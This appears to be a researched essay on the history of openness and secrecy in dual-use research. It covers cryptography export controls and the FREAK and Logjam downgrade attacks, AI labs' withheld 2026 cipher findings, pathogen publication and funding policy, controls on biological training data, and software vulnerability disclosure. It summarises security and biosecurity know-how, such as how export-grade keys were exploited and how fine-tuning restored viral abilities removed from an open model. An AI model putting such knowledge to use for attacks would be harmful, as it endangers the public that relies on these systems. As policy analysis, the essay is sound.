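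In a memo to Stanford's lawyer, Hellman agreed that secrecy about ciphers had been enormously useful in the Second World War. But businesses had not needed encryption in the 1940s, and now they did. Pierce cites an estimate that American banks were moving about $400 billion a day by computer. National security was also a reason to protect bank data, because foreign agents who could tamper with it could do great damage to the economy.

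Inman came to agree with much of Hellman's view. People adopted the new ciphers far more slowly than he had expected, so the NSA lost less foreign intelligence than he had feared. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the decision again, he would be interested in how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies as well as governments. He was speaking more than thirty years later, and outsiders can't check his assessment of the lost intelligence because the NSA doesn't publish which messages it failed to read. Hellman also had second thoughts, saying that he had stopped asking what was right and listened to his ego because the fight promised him more influence than he would ever have again.

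The NSA had more success influencing standards than controlling papers. In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the government's Data Encryption Standard. The NSA wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key has 1/256 as many possibilities as a 64-bit one. In 1979 Inman publicly called the claim that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it "totally false". Documents declassified decades later showed that his denial was misleading at best. Researchers could still publish better ciphers, but most companies bought products that followed the standard.

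### From papers to programs

President Reagan's 1985 directive NSDD-189 keeps federally funded research open unless the government classifies it. It covers both basic and applied work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, but it exempts existing statutory restrictions, which included those in the Arms Export Control Act. A professor could therefore publish a paper on a cipher with little risk, but sending the same cipher abroad as working software might count as exporting a weapon.

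Philip Zimmermann, an American software engineer, tested this in 1991 when he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies soon appeared on the internet and then overseas. Customs officials opened a criminal investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in 1996 without charging him. In the meantime, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. The export rules didn't restrict printed books, so anyone abroad could buy a copy, scan the pages and reconstruct the program.

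Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he challenged the rules in court. Pierce had argued a decade earlier that the rules were an unlawful "prior restraint", meaning that they required people to get the government's permission before speaking, without guaranteeing that a court would review a refusal. The trial judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A panel of the appeals court agreed in May 1999, by two votes to one. The court then withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing, and Bernstein never got a binding appeal ruling.

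Under the new rules of January 2000, people could post encryption source code publicly as long as they notified the government, and companies could export most commercial products with strong keys after a single technical review. Academic cryptographers deserve some of the credit, but American software companies probably deserve at least as much, since they had complained for years that foreign rivals were selling products they were not allowed to match.

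During the 1990s, companies that wanted to export without a special licence built weakened versions of their products, typically with 40-bit keys for encrypting data and 512-bit keys for RSA. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and even the 56-bit standard allowed 65,536 times as many. After 2000 nobody needed these "export-grade" options, but many web servers still supported them.

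In 2015 researchers showed how attackers could exploit export-grade encryption. In an attack named FREAK, somebody sitting between a browser and a website asked the site for an export-grade key, and the site supplied a 512-bit one. Many browsers had a bug that made them accept the weak key even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could then factor the key, for about $100 of rented computing, and read or alter the traffic. A related attack called Logjam, published two months later, worked on about 8% of the million most popular websites. After about a week of computing to prepare for a widely shared 512-bit prime number, the researchers could break each connection that used it in roughly a minute.

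So a rule meant to keep foreign messages readable was still exposing Americans, the people it was supposed to protect, to eavesdropping fifteen years after its repeal. Nobody knows how much harm the rule did, because eavesdropping of this kind leaves little trace.

### Whether cryptographers' own norm changed

This history offers little evidence that the openness norm eroded. Exploitation became easier, at least from the NSA's point of view, and restrictions followed, but they came from officials, and cryptographers mostly responded by publishing. Authors who used voluntary review made a concession by showing their work to the NSA, but they kept the final decision on whether to publish. Cryptographers also continued to publish attacks. In 1982, Shamir openly announced that he had broken a cipher designed by Merkle and Hellman.

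One likely reason is that cryptographers faced almost no penalty for openness, and only the law pushed them towards secrecy. Publication harmed an intelligence agency, while newspapers and scientific journals sided with the researchers and fellow specialists admired the results.

This makes the period a poor guide to research that endangers the public directly. A strong cipher mainly hurts people who want to read other people's messages. Methods for breaking a cipher that everyone depends on can put the public at risk, and in 2026 AI companies began to produce them.

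### The week of 30 November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which hides a secret among equations that contain small random errors. Two US standards designed to withstand quantum computers depend on it, and they save space by using lattices with a repeating algebraic structure. The main result was a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Anthropic used unreleased Claude models for the work, as Otto reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026).

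The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than people had assumed. If n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, a quasi-polynomial such as n^(log₂ n) grows about two-million-fold, while the exponential 2^n grows by a factor with more than 300 digits. Longer keys would therefore add less protection than designers had expected.

This does not mean that anyone can break the keys now in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of outside cryptographers, concludes that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far beyond practical reach. The panel expected somebody to improve the attack soon, but still recommended moving to the new standards because a quantum computer could break the older ciphers with far fewer resources.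 Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its other results strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure.

Anthropic had given the results to several panel members on 16 November and had also shown them to the US government, so full publication followed a private period of two weeks. The cryptographers welcomed such research provided laboratories disclosed it responsibly. Their position is more cautious than Hellman's in 1977 but still far from secrecy.

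Two days later, the NSA and two other US agencies announced in a joint statement that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithms. The NSA also told operators of classified networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography and to remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites and cryptocurrencies use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, pointed out that the NSA had not described these methods as broken and that none of them had official approval for classified networks in the first place.

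Some people took this for the lattice result. On 3 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was not. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms that were already in use. He had learned of it through classified channels. When journalists asked who had made it and why the details were secret, he said those questions were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

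People without the details started guessing, and Soghoian (2026) collected several guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. One software maintainer inferred from the NSA's list that somebody had found a way for ordinary computers to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one such curve, P-256, was "broken" in the cryptographers' sense, which can mean merely that an attack takes less effort than expected. No official source has confirmed either claim. Soghoian worried that panic would lead to a rushed upgrade that took important systems offline. Announcing a flaw without describing it carries that risk, and the companies have published nothing comparable to the proof that Google released when it withheld its quantum circuits.

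### Who decided to withhold the discoveries

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used ciphers.

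The companies are withholding the details, and the government helped decide what they would say. It is not clear how much choice the companies had. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that private talks had been going on since the summer and that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause this line of work, but he couldn't establish whether all of them had done so. Two unnamed sources in a Reuters story carried in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

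The same sources described proposals under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the NSA would get a first look at significant code-breaking findings. Inman never got such measures through Congress in any form. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. One source said some non-American cryptographers could have their own research classified and lose the right to read it.

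The case for withholding an attack is stronger than it was in 1977, because a break in a common cipher could expose almost anyone, and a fix exists but is slow to roll out. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, and US government agencies have until 2035 to finish. During the transition, a published attack would help attackers more than defenders, who already know what they have to install.

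Secrecy is vulnerable to rediscovery. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, which suggests that a third could. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. A lag in general ability doesn't predict how long a particular piece of mathematics will take, but if 90 days is even roughly right here, other laboratories could make similar discoveries well before most users have upgraded. Secrecy might then protect users for some months of a transition that takes years. Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math", and both companies endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things.

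Cryptographers' reaction is hard to judge because academic specialists have said little in public about the undisclosed findings. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised to keep them secret and risk losing access if they talk, so their silence may reflect those terms rather than a belief that secrecy is right. The Reuters sources reported frustration among AI researchers and cryptographers over the pause, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. His company has to deal with that government, and he was not speaking for cryptographers. Nobody outside the talks yet knows whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have published the weaknesses if the NSA had left the choice to them.

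## Dual-use biology: from voluntary restraint to limits on data, 1975 to 2026

Biologists asked for limits on their own work before any government did, and their first concern was accidents. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under laboratory safety rules that got stricter as the risk rose. The rules did not limit what scientists could publish.

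In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations. The guidelines bind only institutions that accept NIH money, as Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. Biology's best-known act of self-restraint therefore soon depended on a funder to enforce it.

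### Mousepox, anthrax and the 1918 flu

In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control wild mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed many vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and some readers feared that the paper would help somebody make smallpox more dangerous. The researchers had considered withholding the result but decided to publish it. Later that year somebody mailed anthrax spores to American news offices and two senators, and five people died.

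The editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other journals responded with a joint statement in February 2003. They accepted that they might occasionally have to change or reject a paper because its potential for harm outweighed its value to society. They also noted that scientists share results at seminars, at meetings and online, so a journal controls only one of several ways that results spread.

The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the geneticist who chaired its committee, recommended that scientists review seven kinds of "experiments of concern" before starting them. These included experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread. The report relied on scientists and journals to govern themselves when it came to publication. It also called for a national advisory board, and the government created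 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004.

In 2005 the board considered two papers on the influenza virus of 1918, which had killed tens of millions of people. One completed the virus's genetic sequence and the other reported recreating the virus. The board voted unanimously for publication because it thought the work would help the world prepare for another pandemic. Two people from outside the field, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy, wrote in the *New York Times* that publishing the sequence was foolish and compared it to the design of a weapon.

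### The bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012

Six years later the board reached the opposite conclusion about another flu virus. Two groups with NIH funding had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads among people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent his to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" (quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*).

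*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the board could only advise the journals and had no legal power over what they printed. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to report the findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments.

The board mainly feared deliberate misuse. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes it as asking whether the knowledge could let someone make a virus that caused a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. Supporters of publication expected the papers to help with vaccines and with monitoring wild birds for dangerous mutations. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board did not think these benefits justified the risk. To a lesser extent, it also worried that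 other laboratories would repeat the work and have an accident.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework partly supports the board. Few laboratories could have made the discovery, but rather more could have followed published instructions. However, two groups had reached similar results at about the same time, so nobody could count on the findings staying secret.

Vaccine developers and health officials in countries with bird flu had good reasons to see the full data and methods, so the board proposed sharing these with qualified people after vetting them. Somebody would have had to run this scheme across many countries, but Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

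Export law made the plan even harder. American rules exempt openly published research, but the National Academies warn that scientists who agree to restrictions on their results may lose the exemption. Sending the missing pages to one vetted colleague abroad might therefore have required a licence, even though publishing them openly would not have.

In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in experiments of this type. The pause lasted a year and covered new work but not the two finished papers. After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication.

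The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reported that officials had by then more or less withdrawn the vetting scheme as too difficult, so members had to choose between full publication and none. They had also received revised manuscripts with more data, and the prevailing view was that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) record a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. Members voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

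Michael Osterholm, a board member who had worked on biosecurity for twenty years, was unhappy with how this happened. He called a classified briefing that had swayed many of his colleagues "useless", and thought that dropping the vetting plan only postponed the problem. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, also saw the reversal as a practical decision, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The votes are therefore weak evidence that the board believed in openness again. Some members had changed their minds about the danger, but none could vote for the option they had all preferred in December.

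*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. Fouchier's followed in June, after the Dutch government had granted the export licence that it insisted he needed.

### Control moves from papers to grants

According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the NSABB proposed general rules for dual-use research in 2007, but successive administrations gave no official response. The bird flu papers prompted the government to issue a policy on 29 March 2012, the day the board reconvened, for federally funded work on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. If an experiment fell into one of seven categories, officials had to review it and could require a plan to reduce the risk. If milder measures were not enough, they could classify the research or stop funding it, the Federation of American Scientists reported (FAS 2012).

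In 2014, a second policy made universities and other institutions share the job of identifying such work. That October, the government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review before funding.

Reviewing a project before it starts has an advantage over reviewing the paper, because nobody yet has a dangerous result to leak. It also avoids much of the legal trouble that weakened the cryptography controls, since the government can decline to fund an experiment without forbidding anyone to speak.

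As several speakers told the National Academies, the list of 15 agents caught harmless studies of listed pathogens and missed worrying studies of unlisted ones. In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (Science, 2024) attributed the change to the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. NIH (2025) planned to apply the policy from 6 May 2025.

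On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" (work that makes a biological agent more harmful) and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. NIH withdrew its plan and in June told grant holders how it would end or suspend the affected projects.

The replacement came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, drops the list of agents and defines danger by outcome. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. Five of the seven closely match the experiments of concern that scientists had listed in the Fink report more than twenty years earlier. The other two are making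 a host population more susceptible to an agent and recreating an extinct or eradicated one.

Scientists can still get money for work that merely has the potential for such an outcome, provided a new independent body reviews it and the funder is satisfied it is not dangerous gain-of-function research. The two categories are hard to tell apart because the policy bans experiments with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and sends those with a "non-trivial likelihood" to review, but attaches no number to either term. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", in a news story summarised by SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

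The policy covers publication in much less detail. Journals "should consider" setting up their own reviews, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. However, funders can require researchers to follow a plan for sharing information, including telling a publisher about the risk before submitting a manuscript.

As of December 2026, the new system is only partly in place. The policy's two deadlines for agency guidance, at 120 and 180 days, fall in mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued the guidance and the review system exists. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed flagged projects as paused until NIH set its own requirements. Researchers with a paused project may therefore have to wait into 2027 to learn whether they can resume it. NIH (2026) is also drafting a replacement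 for the laboratory safety guidelines that came out of Asilomar.

### What became cheaper and what stayed hard

The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $500 by 2022. The cost of making DNA has fallen more slowly, but it is now a small fraction of what it was in 2000. In 2002 American scientists made poliovirus without starting from a natural sample, which meant that a published sequence could sometimes replace access to the virus itself. This made publishing a sequence riskier than it had been when only people with a sample could do much with it.

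AI makes biological discoveries easier both to make and to use. Models trained on biological data can propose new sequences, and researchers have already used them to design working viruses that infect bacteria, though not people. General-purpose chatbots make discoveries easier to use by giving advice, and frontier models can already help troubleshoot laboratory work, as Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*.

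The need for laboratory skill is still a barrier to making biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to make them in the early 1990s but is not known to have hurt anyone with them, though it did kill people with nerve gas. Much of what an experimenter needs to know comes from practice, and papers usually leave it out. A chatbot that can diagnose a failed experiment lowers this barrier, much as a tool that repairs a broken attack script helps a novice hacker, but it can't do the physical work.

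Governments can also control materials. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on synthetic DNA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security group, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Private laboratories that take no federal money can buy elsewhere, and NTI wants Congress to close this gap.

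Screening leaves scientific papers alone, and it still works after dangerous information has got out.

### Data that AI models learn from

Some AI developers have tried to keep dangerous abilities out of their models by leaving viruses out of the training data. ESM3, which generates proteins, was trained without viral proteins and did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, was trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. It did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

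But Evo 2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and train it further. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors did this with the kind of data that had been excluded, the model got better at predicting human viruses. Excluding data from training is therefore only as effective as the controls on access to the data, and most of the data are on the internet.

Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose to control new data at the source. They sort it into five Biosecurity Data Levels by what an AI model could learn from it. The name is modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

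| Level | What the data could teach a model | What access would require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with usage logs, download limits and alerts for unusual behaviour |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection | The above, plus accredited identity, hardware keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
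| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or medicines | The above, plus approval of each use and work inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential human pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | The above, plus screening in advance and the strictest monitoring |

In the secure environments of the top two levels, researchers would send their programs to the data instead of downloading it, and somebody would check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, a British system for analysing patient records, already works this way, but nobody has yet shown that the method works for training large AI models. A model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay in the secure environment, because its parameters might contain the dangerous knowledge.

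Scientists would classify a project before collecting any data. A local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and a new Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the most worrying projects itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. Unlike the grant rules, the system would cover privately funded researchers. Congress would have to create the board and pay for the secure computers, although NIH could start with rules for its own grantees.

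The levels rest on Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does, not just its sequence, to learn the most dangerous skills. They concede that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, data in level 1 could become nearly as sensitive as data in level 4, and the narrow restrictions would have to cover more data.

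For now, though, experiments are expensive and computing is easy to get, so it makes sense to control the data. Doing so might even let developers share more, because releasing a model openly is safer if attackers can't get the data needed to restore a missing ability.

NTI has proposed managed access for biological AI tools themselves. Developers would match access to a tool's danger, so that anyone could use a harmless one but only approved users could run one that could help design a pathogen. A developer can do this by keeping the model on its own servers and letting approved users send it requests. A company can afford that more easily than a university laboratory, which would have to maintain the service for years after its grant ran out. Academic committees also tend to give much less credit for a restricted tool than for one that everyone can download.

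### The COVID-19 objection

Limits like these might have slowed the response to COVID-19. On 11 January 2020 a team led by the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen made the genome of the new coronavirus public, and within days Moderna had designed its vaccine. Other Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus more than a week earlier, but officials had told them not to publish. Under the proposed levels, the genome of a new human virus would start at level 1 or higher, and anyone requesting it would be checked before getting access.

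Bloomfield and colleagues reply that nearly all biological data would remain open and that governments should lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. They also argue that rules made calmly now would be better than rules made in a panic. These replies answer much of the objection, but the outbreak exception would have to work very fast. When Zhang's team released the genome, China had officially reported only 41 cases and one death, and an official might not have called that outbreak significant.

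An exception for the virus causing the outbreak might also miss data on its relatives. Moderna's vaccine used a way of stabilising a viral protein that scientists had worked out years earlier on MERS, another coronavirus. The proposal would not restrict existing data of that kind, and vaccine developers could apply for new data, but applying would take time, and a researcher who didn't know the data mattered might never apply. "Nearly all data" is less reassuring to virologists than to other biologists, because level 1 alone includes sequences from every virus that infects an animal or a plant.

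### Who wanted the restrictions

Scientists themselves called for the pauses of 1974 and 2012, wrote most of the list of dangerous experiments and designed the data levels. But their restraint mostly concerned which experiments to do and how to do them safely, and they changed much less about publishing the results. Philip Campbell of *Nature* told the National Academies that the journal had sought technical assessments of six worrying papers in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none because of the risk. One of the few exceptions was in 2013, when the discoverers of a botulinum toxin withheld its sequence.

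Many biologists had hardly noticed the argument. Tim Stearns, then a biologist at Stanford, told the same committee that people could succeed at a very high level with "essentially no engagement with this issue". This fits poorly with Kaufman's account that the lack of a quick fix makes a field cautious, since biologists should then have become guarded about publishing long ago. Most carried on as before, and the people who did become cautious were largely security specialists, advisers and officials.

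Funders and governments imposed nearly all the lasting rules, usually after a shock such as the bird flu papers or COVID-19. Cheaper technology made officials more nervous, but it doesn't explain the timing well, since prices fell steadily and the rules came in bursts. The 2026 funding ban exempts purely computational research, unless it involves a country or organisation on a list of concern, even though AI keeps making computational work easier. For now, the White House will only convene a group to monitor that work.

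The data levels are a better example of easier exploitation leading to restriction, because their authors give AI's growing abilities as the reason. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of AI systems, including through controls on data, after a 2025 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar. This is the clearest sign so far that the norm among biologists is changing, although people who sign such statements are rarely typical of their field.

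The developers who left out viral data also did so before anyone required it. But Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that these developers have no expert guidance on which data are dangerous and have to make their "best guess". Other developers often release biological models without even basic safety checks. If biologists already shared an expectation about dangerous data, developers would at least know what to leave out.

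## Vulnerability research: from full disclosure to embargoes, and the pressure on embargoes in 2026

People who find software flaws can usually report them to a vendor who can fix them, an option biologists lack. For a long time, many vendors did not act on these reports. Much of the history of disclosure is about how to get vendors to act without helping attackers in the meantime.

### From private reports to full disclosure

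In November 1988 a program written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines. The US Defense Department responded by funding CERT, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon. CERT took reports of flaws in confidence, passed them to vendors and generally warned the public once a fix was ready. At first CERT set no deadline, so a vendor could leave a flaw unfixed indefinitely. Meanwhile, users didn't know they were at risk, and an attacker who had found the same flaw could keep using it.

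Finders gained little from this arrangement and sometimes got into trouble. Space Rogue belonged to L0pht, a group of Boston hackers who published flaws in the 1990s. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (2026), he remembers vendors who routinely ignored reports and threatened to sue the people who sent them.

Many finders turned to full disclosure, which means publishing everything about a flaw at once, whether or not a fix exists. From 1993 their main outlet was the Bugtraq mailing list, where posts often included working attack code. Finders got credit from their peers, and system administrators could test their machines and switch off whatever was vulnerable. Vendors got bad publicity and a strong reason to fix flaws quickly. Attackers got the same details on the same day, which mattered most to those too unskilled to find the flaw themselves.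 Supporters argued that skilled attackers were already trading flaws in private, so silence mostly kept the victims ignorant. Space Rogue still thinks public embarrassment is one reason vendors began to take security research seriously.

In October 2001, Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, attacked the practice in an essay called "It's Time to End Information Anarchy". It followed a summer of destructive worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. One of them, Code Red, had infected about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. Culp objected to step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws, though not to discussion of the flaws themselves. He argued that administrators didn't need such instructions, just as someone taking an aspirin doesn't need to know how to cause a headache.

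His best example, Code Red, was also awkward for him, because Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw almost a month before the worm appeared and hundreds of thousands of machines still didn't have it. Publishing less detail might have slowed the worm's author, but faster patching would also have limited the worm's spread. Bruce Schneier replied in his newsletter that vendors had ignored flaws until publicity forced them to act, and would ignore them again if the publicity stopped. Neither man could easily prove his case, since nobody could observe the same flaw both published and kept secret.

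### Deadlines and money

The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which a finder reports a vulnerability privately and publication follows later. CERT had already adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and over the following decade most large vendors and many finders accepted some version of this arrangement. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, describes the terms from the perspective of those who receive reports. Finders offered insight that was hard to come by and kept it private until a fix was out. In return, they expected a prompt answer, credit and an understanding that nobody would take them to court.

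In theory, attackers did worst under this bargain. They usually learned of a flaw only when the patch came out, and could then attack only users who were slow to install it.

Finders could also sell what they knew. The security company iDefense began buying flaws in 2002, and the Zero Day Initiative followed in 2005. Both passed the flaws on to vendors, so the finder got paid, the vendor got a free report and the buyer could protect its own customers early. Governments and the brokers who supplied them paid more, but they wanted flaws that stayed unfixed. Charlie Miller, a former NSA employee, described in 2007 how he had sold one to a US government agency for $50,000. He didn't know the going rate, and he could hardly prove that his flaw was real without giving it away. Google's quantum team later solved that second problem with a zero-knowledge proof. By 2019 the broker Zerodium was advertising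 up to $2.5 million for one way to take over an Android phone.

In this market, buyers paid finders to keep quiet, so vendors received no reports. The buyers were intelligence services and police forces, who are attackers to anyone whose phone they break into. Many vendors eventually offered their own rewards, though Microsoft did not do so until 2013.

Google's Project Zero, founded in 2014, made coordinated disclosure stricter by giving every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishing it whether or not it was fixed. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft said the decision felt more like a "gotcha" than a principle. Google later added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors who had a fix scheduled. From 2021 it usually held back technical details for 30 days after a timely fix so that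 users could install it.

The deadline seems to have worked. Vendors fixed 93% of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021, and their average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. Vendors were also improving for other reasons, and a team backed by Google can apply pressure that a lone finder can't. Still, the 90-day deadline, which many other groups copied, gave finders a respectable way to publish, gave vendors a date they could plan for and limited how long an attacker who had independently found the flaw could use it unnoticed.

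### China's 2021 rule

An embargo relies on its participants wanting the flaw fixed. Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies that supply network products in China to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The regulations also generally bar finders from publishing a flaw before a fix exists, and they prohibit giving an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's supplier.

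This is formally a legally required version of coordinated disclosure, and vendors still get their reports, but officials learn of a flaw long before most vendors can fix it. If officials passed it to state hackers on the second day of a 90-day embargo, users would be exposed for 88 days while everyone else involved believed the flaw was still secret.

There is some evidence that this happens. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso described how the ministry shares vulnerability reports with other bodies, including some tied to the Ministry of State Security, which runs much of China's foreign hacking. Microsoft noted in 2022 that Chinese state groups had used more previously unknown flaws in the rule's first year, and it thought the rule was a likely reason. But those groups were growing more capable anyway, and nobody outside China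 has publicly traced a particular flaw from a mandatory report to an attack.

The effects on finders and foreign vendors are easier to see. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported a very serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used free software, to the foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the government promptly. Microsoft used to give many security companies early details of its patches. In August 2025, after attacks on its SharePoint software had raised suspicions of a leak, it stopped sending sample attack code to companies in countries that make them report flaws to the state. The Chinese rule therefore reduced what foreigners were willing to share with Chinese defenders. Because the state imposed the rule, we can infer little from it about what Chinese researchers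 think of openness.

### The case against embargoes in 2026

In a June 2026 essay, Valsorda argued that the bargain has lost most of its value. He wrote that language models now find flaws about as well as almost any security researcher, and that both maintainers and attackers can run them. A report no longer contains a rare insight, and keeping it confidential offers less protection because attackers can look for flaws with their own model instead of waiting for someone to publish. The hard part is now working out which suspected flaws are real, and a stranger's report doesn't help much with that. Valsorda was uncomfortable with this conclusion. Days earlier he had argued that curl, a data-transfer program built into an enormous range of devices, was going too far by closing its reporting channels for a month.

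Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, had an experience in August that seemed to bear this out. Someone had privately told him about a flaw in a web library. He recounts in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) that about ten minutes after he proposed a fix in public, his own website began receiving probes that matched it. He also found that an AI agent could locate the flaw from a rough description. Schneier (2026) relayed the story in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, along with programmer Simon Willison's comment that discovery at this speed looks incompatible with the way open-source projects run embargoes.

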